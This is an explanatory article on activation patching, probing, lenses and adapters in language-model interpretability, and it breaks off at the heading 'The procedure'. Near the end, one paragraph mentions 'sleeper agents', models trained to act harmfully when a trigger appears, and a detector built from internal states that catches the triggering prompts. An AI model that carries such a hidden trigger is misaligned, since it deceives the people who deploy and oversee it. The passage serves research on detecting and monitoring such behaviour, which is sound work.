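# Activation patching as a test of whether model components and adapters are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour

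## What are components and adapters, and what does it mean to say that one causes a behaviour?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs it on a second input, replaces the matching numbers with the saved ones, and measures how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024), though some researchers use "causal tracing" only for one early variant.

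Researchers can apply the same method to a network that has been trained further for a new purpose. Often the extra training changes only small added modules, called adapters, and leaves the original network as it was. Researchers can then ask whether a new behaviour depends on the adapters, or on one of them. To understand that question, we need to know what the parts of a network are and what "depends" means.

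### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector. The model then applies a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). Each block computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in. The stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks have added so far, and whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. *A Mathematical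 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The largest GPT-2 has 25 in each of its 48 layers. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at each earlier position, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

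output_i = W_O (a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i)

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and v_j is the value at j. In the Colosseum prompt, the query at "in" may match the key at the end of "Colosseum". If it does, the head moves information about the landmark to "in", where the model predicts the next word. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another.

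An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this as a memory lookup, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the input and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the response.

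After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "in" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the work on patching uses only two of the logits. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". If the two logits are 15 and 12, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Rome" about 20 times the probability of "Paris" (e³ ≈ 20). Raising every logit equally changes neither the difference nor the probabilities.

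Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the original token vector, one for each head and one for each MLP block. (This holds exactly only if one treats the normalisation step before the unembedding as a constant.) Each term measures only what that part adds directly to the logit. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the "Rome" logit and still have a large effect on it, because later blocks compute something different without that head.

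Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced such indirect routes in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model, they blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. From this and further experiments, they concluded that early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the representation of its last token, the relation ("is in") passes to the final position, and heads in the upper layers then extract the fact that fits. They saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Other transformers can work differently. According to *Do All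 Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, show the strongest effects in early attention layers, where GPT-2 shows them in early MLP blocks.

An activation is the vector that one of these parts produces on a given input. A component here means any part whose activation a researcher can replace: a whole layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron or an adapter.

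*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the attention output at the newest position requires the keys and values of all earlier positions, but only its own query. When a model generates more than one token, software therefore keeps the old keys and values for every layer in a KV cache and discards the old queries. This speeds up generation but uses more memory. Within the network, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through their keys and values. If a researcher alters an activation at "Colosseum" after that token's keys and values have been cached, and does not update the cache, the next word will be the same as before.

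### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing network, the base model, further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so each new task produces another complete copy of the network, and the effects of training are spread over every matrix. Adapters began as a way to avoid storing a full copy for each task. An adapter is a small set of new weights trained while the base model's weights stay frozen.

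Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the bottleneck adapter for transformers. It takes a vector h and returns

h + W_up f(W_down h)

The matrix W_down reduces h from d numbers to m numbers, where m is much smaller than d, f is a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to d numbers. If the weights start near zero, the second term is tiny and the adapter barely changes h, so training starts very close to the base model. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every layer, one after the attention block and one after the MLP block, each before that block's output joins the residual stream. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, their adapters averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task.

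The design in widest use today is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). Where the base model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes

W x + s B A x

W stays frozen. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. The number r, called the rank, limits what the adapter can do, because B A x is always a combination of at most r fixed directions. The scale s is a constant, α/r in the original design, where the engineer picks α. Some later versions use α/√r, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's adapter library, PEFT. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the added term is zero at first.

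A LoRA can be much smaller than the weight matrix it modifies. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA for it holds 8 × 4,096 numbers in A and as many in B, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 as many as the matrix.

Despite its small size, a LoRA adapter often performs as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. Adapters on the MLP matrices also did clearly better than adapters on the attention matrices, the only ones Hu and his co-authors had adapted, even with about the same number of trained parameters. These results don't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same performance through the same internal mechanisms,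 so findings about how adapters work may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Adapters are convenient for causal questions because researchers can turn them off. LoRA has no nonlinear function between A and B, so an engineer can compute the product s B A once and add it to W, which is called merging and makes the model run faster. Until it is merged, the adapter is a separate path, and skipping that path leaves W x, exactly what the base model computes. According to Hugging Face's *Tuners*, a reference page for PEFT, a model with all its adapters disabled gives the base model's output. Engineers already rely on this in ordinary training. The uses of PyTorch's *disable_adapter* include training methods that repeatedly compare the model with a fixed reference version of itself, which is the same model with its adapters off. A network fine-tuned with an unmerged adapter therefore contains its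 own base model, and a researcher can run both on the same prompt and compare them activation by activation.

Switching off an adapter does not always restore the original model. Houlsby and colleagues also trained new layer-normalisation parameters (the numbers that rescale vectors between blocks), so removing only their bottleneck modules does not bring back the original network. LoRA has an optional setting that also trains the base model's bias terms, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* warns that disabling such an adapter does not restore the base model's output. The LoRA variant LoRA-GA changes the base weights before training starts. In each case, switching off the adapter leaves a partly changed base model that was never trained in that form, and a comparison with it would mix the adapter's effect with that of the other changes.

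### Present, used, needed or enough

A researcher might say that a certain head "is responsible for" the answer "Rome". This could mean that the head's output contains information about where the Colosseum is, or that the network uses that information to produce "Rome". It could also mean that the network cannot produce "Rome" without the head, or that it needs nothing besides the head. People often fail to distinguish these claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next.

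Presence is the easiest of these to establish. In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal state carries information about anything it statistically depends on. A person's heart rate, for example, carries information about how excited they are. When a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain activity may record the texture of the walls in fine detail and in a form that is easy to read out, even if the texture has no effect on where the rat goes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result in human vision. Scientists could decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

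An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) shows why even a perfect correlation doesn't establish causation. Whenever Lambert attends a seminar, the seminar is good. His remarks may make it good, or he may say little and have a knack for picking good seminars in advance. In both cases, his presence is a reason to think the seminar will be good, but only in the first does it make the seminar good. The attendance records would look the same either way. We could tell the two explanations apart by keeping Lambert at home one week and seeing how the seminar goes.

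Whether a model uses information is therefore a causal question. Under Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activations represents something only if it bears information about that thing and the system uses the information to perform its task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a feature, a particular direction in the model's activations, that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature affects the model's behaviour and does not merely correlate with it. That seems right, but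 the network does not reach ten times the maximum on its own, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it ordinarily does. It also doesn't show whether the model could talk about the bridge without the feature.

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when a researcher replaces the component's contribution and lets the rest of the network respond. A component is *sufficient* for a behaviour, in a stated context, if supplying that component's contribution alone brings the behaviour back. A key to a locked door shows how the two can differ. If two keys fit the lock, either is sufficient to open the door but neither is necessary. If only one key fits but the door is also bolted, the key is necessary but not sufficient.

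When an intervention removes a component and leaves the rest of the network to respond, the rest may make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues describe this in zebra finches. Silencing a particular song region in the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Whether the region counts as necessary therefore depends on how, and for how long, the rest of the brain has been able to adjust.

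Patching has separate tests for whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither finding implies the other. In logic, "A is sufficient for B" is equivalent to "B is necessary for A", but here both terms describe the same component in relation to the same behaviour, and the behaviour depends on the component, not the reverse. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes is closer to what one should expect inside a network. He proposed that a cause is at least an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a head that carries information about the Colosseum to the last position has no useful effect unless earlier blocks have put that information where the head reads it. The whole arrangement may be enough to produce "Rome", but some other arrangement might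 have been enough too.

A causal claim about an adapter must state its context, because the term B A x depends on x, which comes from the base model's own processing of the prompt. An adapter can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour only when added to a particular base model, on a particular kind of input, with the other adapters either on or off.

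## Why can probing and the logit lens not show that a component is used?

Probing and the logit lens read a network's internal states without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. Both methods take little compute, and researchers have learned a good deal from them about what networks represent. But the network computes the same thing whether or not anyone reads its states, so a reading alone can't show which parts of a state affect the output.

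### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's middle layers distinguish nouns from verbs. She runs the model on sentences that linguists have already labelled and records the activation h at each word. The model's own weights stay frozen. She then fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. A linear probe computes

softmax(A h + b)

which gives a probability for every possible label. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Finally, she scores the probe on sentences that she kept out of the training set.

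The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, which has to be compared with a baseline. If 59% of words belong to one class, a probe that always predicts that class is right 59% of the time. For yes-or-no properties, many studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

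Some researchers replace the linear formula with a small multilayer perceptron. It can find information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. Both kinds of classifier are separate from the model, and they are trained and scored on labels from people, without using the model's own output.

### How the logit lens and the tuned lens work

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final state, applying the model's own last normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

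LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

The final state is h_ℓ plus everything the later blocks add, so the logit lens in effect sets those additions to zero. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can apply the lens at every layer to see where "Rome" enters the top ten predictions.

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, where the predictions approach the final answer more or less steadily from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it works badly on several other models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the Pythia models with 160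 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

There are two likely reasons. Later blocks may add something that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out. Middle layers may also store information along different directions from those that the unembedding expects. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

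Training makes the tuned lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. Because the target is the model's output rather than a human label, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the output doesn't reflect. Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting text.

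A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B can also be used on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one set of conversations, it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text it was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from the model's output. Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can therefore often use the same lens for both. However, the two models could look alike through the lens and still use the information differently.

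"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested whether the lens relied on the same information as the model, rather than assuming so from its good predictions. The paper identified the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output. Removing those directions from the model's own states also tended to change the model's output disproportionately. This is evidence that the model uses those directions, but it comes from changing the model's states, which the lens does not do.

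### A small counterexample

Consider a toy model that takes a film review and answers "good" or "bad". After its middle layer, the residual stream at the last position holds the state (p, q), followed by a third coordinate r, which is still zero. The coordinate p is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, so it copies the correct label. The coordinate q is +1 if the review contains the word "great" and −1 if it doesn't. The later layer adds 2q to r. The unembedding uses only r, giving "good" a logit of r and "bad" a logit of −r. Nothing after the middle layer uses p. (The example leaves out normalisation.)

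A probe trained to recognise favourable reviews will rely on p, because p is always right and q is right only some of the time, and it will score 100%. At the same layer r = 0, so the logit lens gives both answers a logit of zero on every review. The model's answer is already settled at this layer, and the correct label plays no part in it, but a researcher with only these two results would probably conclude that the model has worked out the correct label and hasn't yet begun to form its answer.

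Changing the coordinates one at a time shows this. Take a favourable review that contains "great":

| State (p, q, r) after the middle layer | Probe's answer | Logit lens, "good" minus "bad" | Model's final output, "good" minus "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), unchanged | favourable | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, 1, 0), p flipped | unfavourable | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0), q flipped | favourable | 0 | −4 |

Flipping p changes the probe's prediction but not the model's output, while flipping q reverses the output without changing the result of either the probe or the logit lens.

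A tuned lens does better here, because its matrix can move 2q into the place of r, exactly as the later layer does. But suppose that in its training data every favourable review contains "great" and no unfavourable one does. Then p and q are always equal, so the lens can match the model's output equally well from p, q or a mixture of the two, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish the correct solution from the others.

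A newer method, the Jacobian lens, would find q even then. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how it replaces the tuned lens's fitted matrix with the average derivative of the final state with respect to the middle one. In the toy model, the derivative of r is 0 with respect to p and 2 with respect to q, regardless of how p and q are correlated. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so this lens already contains a kind of intervention. But it averages over many prompts, and it can be wrong about large changes in a network whose later layers are strongly nonlinear.

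A real network could carry a coordinate like p. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Training does not reliably remove this information, because leaving it there does not make the model's predictions worse.

### From control tasks to amnesic probing

The earliest well-known objection to probing was that a high score might reflect the probe's own learning, because a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from a state that merely identifies the word. This problem is more basic than whether the model uses the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. They took the standard task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random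 label that it keeps in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look equivalent by accuracy alone. Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

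*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is just to memorise each word's label. Selectivity therefore compares a probe's performance on two quite different tasks.

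Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore compares the probes with controls trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers it focused on, all 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

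Such controls strengthen the evidence that information is present, but they don't show that the model uses it. In the toy model, the probe on p would pass any control task because p contains the label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. If a model uses a property, they reasoned, then removing that property from its states should make it perform worse. For a property that lies along a single direction w, removal means subtracting the part of h that points along w:

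h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

Most properties are encoded in many directions, so they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats this on what remains until no new classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied INLP to the last layer of BERT, an early Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

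| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

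Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% baseline, yet removing that information didn't harm word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage done by removal. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode without affecting the output.

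That result applies to one layer and one way of running the model. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, but the experiment above hid none. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletion lowered accuracy slightly less in both cases, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may use the information before it reaches the last one.

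The large drops in the table have a different problem, which is that removing a property can remove much else with it. Removing the fine-grained parts of speech, for example, deleted 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments. In that reproduction, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so those two drops are not evidence that BERT uses the properties.

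Dobrzeniecka and her co-authors then tried two more precise ways of removing a property. For each label, mean projection deletes one direction, the difference between the average state with that label and the average of all the other states. LEACE provably removes all the information a linear classifier could find. Each method needed to delete only 45 directions for the fine-grained parts of speech. Word prediction fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and to 71.0% with LEACE, while deleting 45 random directions left it near 94%. When they supplied the correct labels to the altered model and retrained its output stage, accuracy rose to about 97%. The original conclusion about parts of speech therefore holds, but the loss is 23 to 29 points rather than 82. They did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary experiments.

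If removing a property damages the output and random deletion does not, we have good evidence that the model uses the property. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same answer another way. Linear removal can also miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

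### A model that misses hazards its states contain

The gap between the information in a model's activations and the information it uses could matter a great deal in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged that 144 did, and the model's replies flagged 65 of those. A linear probe on the model's activations at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The study describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

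That figure is too high. It subtracts the share of hazards the model flagged (45%) from an AUROC (98%), and these measure different things. The researchers also detected flags by searching the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies addressed to the care coordinator. A better search found that the model had flagged 105 of the 144 hazards.

The probe may not have measured medical knowledge, either. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 were hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better than that, so it probably found some real signs of danger, but part of its success may come from differences in writing style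 between the two sources.

Basu and his co-authors then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's states. They averaged the states for hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and scaled the result to length 1. In each new run, they added this direction to the residual stream at layer 22, at the last token of the prompt. At a strength of 1.0, the model caught 6 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed and missed 6 of the 65 it had previously caught. A nearly identical experiment at layer 23 corrected 5 misses and disrupted 5 correct detections, while a random direction there corrected 7 and disrupted 7.

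The study calls the layer-22 experiment "activation patching", but the experiment added a chosen direction to the activations, which is usually called steering, rather than copying an activation from one run into another. Patching gives the network a state that it produced on some input, whereas steering shifts the state along an average difference by an amount the researcher picks. The results here depended heavily on that amount. At a strength of 5.0, the layer-22 direction corrected 16 cases and disrupted 5, while a random direction of the same strength at layer 23 corrected 3 and disrupted 9.

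The null result at low strength doesn't show that the model doesn't use its information about hazards, because a vector of length 1 may have been too small to have an effect. More importantly, the experiment did not alter the information that the probe had found. The added direction separates caught hazards from missed ones, while the probe separates hazards from harmless cases. At layer 23, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was only 0.50 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Testing whether the model uses the hazard information would require removing or exchanging it and checking whether the replies change.

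The logit lens did not help either. Basu and colleagues looked for words such as "911" and "emergency" at the last token of the prompt. Even for hazards that the model later flagged, the average rank of these words at the final layer was 13,380 out of about 152,000 tokens. This is unsurprising because that position predicts only the first token of the reply, and the warning may come many words later.

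### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

In the triage study, a probe found information that steering mostly failed to act on. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected the same pattern in simpler tasks and found the reverse. His experiments used function vectors, which encode a task rather than an answer. To make one for naming capital cities, he ran a model on the same questions with five worked examples and with none, then subtracted the average state without examples from the average state with them. Adding the vector to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

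He tested 12 tasks on 6 models, making 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if the model's average accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token in the top ten on more than 10% of prompts. Both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in 1. Steering succeeded where the lens failed in 10, and the lens succeeded where steering failed in only 3. In one of the widest gaps, Llama 3.1 8B output the correct capital up to 88% of the time with a vector added at layer 4, while the lens never did better than 5.6% at any layer.

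Nadaf checked whether a better decoder would close these gaps, which number 14 in this analysis, not 10. A tuned lens closed one. But his version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, whereas Belrose et al.'s tuned lens can mix coordinates. The restricted version would also fail in the toy model above, because it cannot move q into the place of r. Its failure to close the other 13 gaps is therefore weak evidence that the answers are absent.

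The other, stronger check used a probe with a hidden layer. He trained it on each model's states, tested it on questions absent from its training data, and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. This closed 5 of the 10 gaps. For the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 9B's instruction-tuned version, the probe had the correct letter in its top ten 91% of the time, against 35% for the control and only 8% for the logit lens. The control also showed that a high score can be misleading. On the task of naming an object's colour, the probes scored between 82% and 88%, but the control probes scored between 88% and 99%, because there are so few common colours that a probe can do well without using the object.

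Half of the gaps thus reflect what the decoder could read, not what the state contained. The other half may have arisen because the states contained no answer to decode. Nadaf applied the lens and the probes to runs without the vector, and in 7 of the 10 cases the model on its own answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The scoring also differed. A steered reply, usually up to five tokens long, counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it, but the lens had to decode the answer's first token in the very next position.

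He also applied the logit lens to the steered runs. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, adding the vector for colours raised the lens's score from 1% to 92%. In Llama's base model, adding the vector for capitals left the score at 8% or less. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into the residual stream in the Mistral family but redirect later computation in the Llama family. That would fit the results, though he didn't test which later components respond.

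Successful steering shows that the layers after the injection respond to the vector by producing the right kind of answer. It doesn't show that the model ever produces such a vector when it answers without steering, and an added vector can even act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment has the same limitation.

### What observation is good for

Reading a model's activations takes far less computation than changing them. One run records the activations at every layer, and fitting a linear probe to them takes little computing power, whereas a test by intervention needs a new run for every component and position tested. Probes and lenses are therefore a sensible way to choose which components and positions to test, and Barez and colleagues consider probing most productive as a source of hypotheses for later causal tests.

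Using a probe to rule something out is less safe. Elazar et al. wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. But Barez et al. argue that low accuracy does not show the information is absent, and they seem to be right. Nadaf's first-letter example shows how completely a decoder can miss information that a more flexible one finds.

Strong correlations can also mislead about which components matter most. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded very strongly to one particular name. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, so it did contribute,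 but the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts with 15 such features removed together. More selective features tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56).

Some purposes don't require showing that the model uses a signal. A monitor, for example, only has to predict behaviour, and it can do so from a signal that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In a 2024 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between the model's internal states just after it answered "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous and its states just after it answered "no". They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the detector identified the prompts that would set off that behaviour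 with an AUROC above 0.99.

The designer of a monitor has to be clear about what it should predict. In the toy model, p perfectly predicts whether a review is favourable but is a poor predictor of the model's answer. A hospital could use the triage probe to flag dangerous messages whether or not the model uses the same information in its replies. To get advance warning of the model's own mistakes, the hospital would need to test the probe against those mistakes.

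A monitor can keep working even when the feature it relies on has lost much of its influence. When Munigety reworded the prompts or used unfamiliar names, the features he studied could still respond to the same names as before, but removing those features had much less effect on the model's answer.

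## How is an activation patching experiment run?

In the toy film-review model, we could flip p and q by hand because we knew what they meant. In a real network, we usually don't know in advance what the activations mean, so we copy replacement values from another run.

### Where the method and its names come from

The underlying idea comes from statistics. Suppose a drug treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients on the drug take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, asked how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin. To define this, he imagined withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken while on it. Any change in the patient's health must then come from the aspirin. If x stands for taking the drug,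 x* for not taking it, Z for the amount of aspirin and Y for the patient's health,

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The natural direct effect is the change from giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level. Doctors can rarely measure the natural direct or indirect effect, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But a researcher can run a neural network on both inputs and combine activations from the two runs in any way they choose.

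Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They did the same with attention weights. In GPT-2 small, on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

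*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention, which tests a hypothesis about what a state encodes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that one of the network's internal states holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace that state with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. This test is demanding because the hypothesis predicts the exact output, not just that it will change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to quantities that a network spreads over many neurons.

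Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching they called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and then restored one state at a time to its value from the clean run. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

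Several names are used for nearly the same operation. Causal mediation analysis is the broader statistical framework, which also covers direct effects. An interchange intervention copies a state between runs on two ordinary inputs, often to test what the state encodes. "Causal tracing" can mean either the version that corrupts the input with noise or copying clean states into any corrupted run, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. They call copying from clean to corrupted *denoising*, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. They call copying from corrupted to clean *noising*, which other researchers call resample ablation, and it tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

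### The procedure

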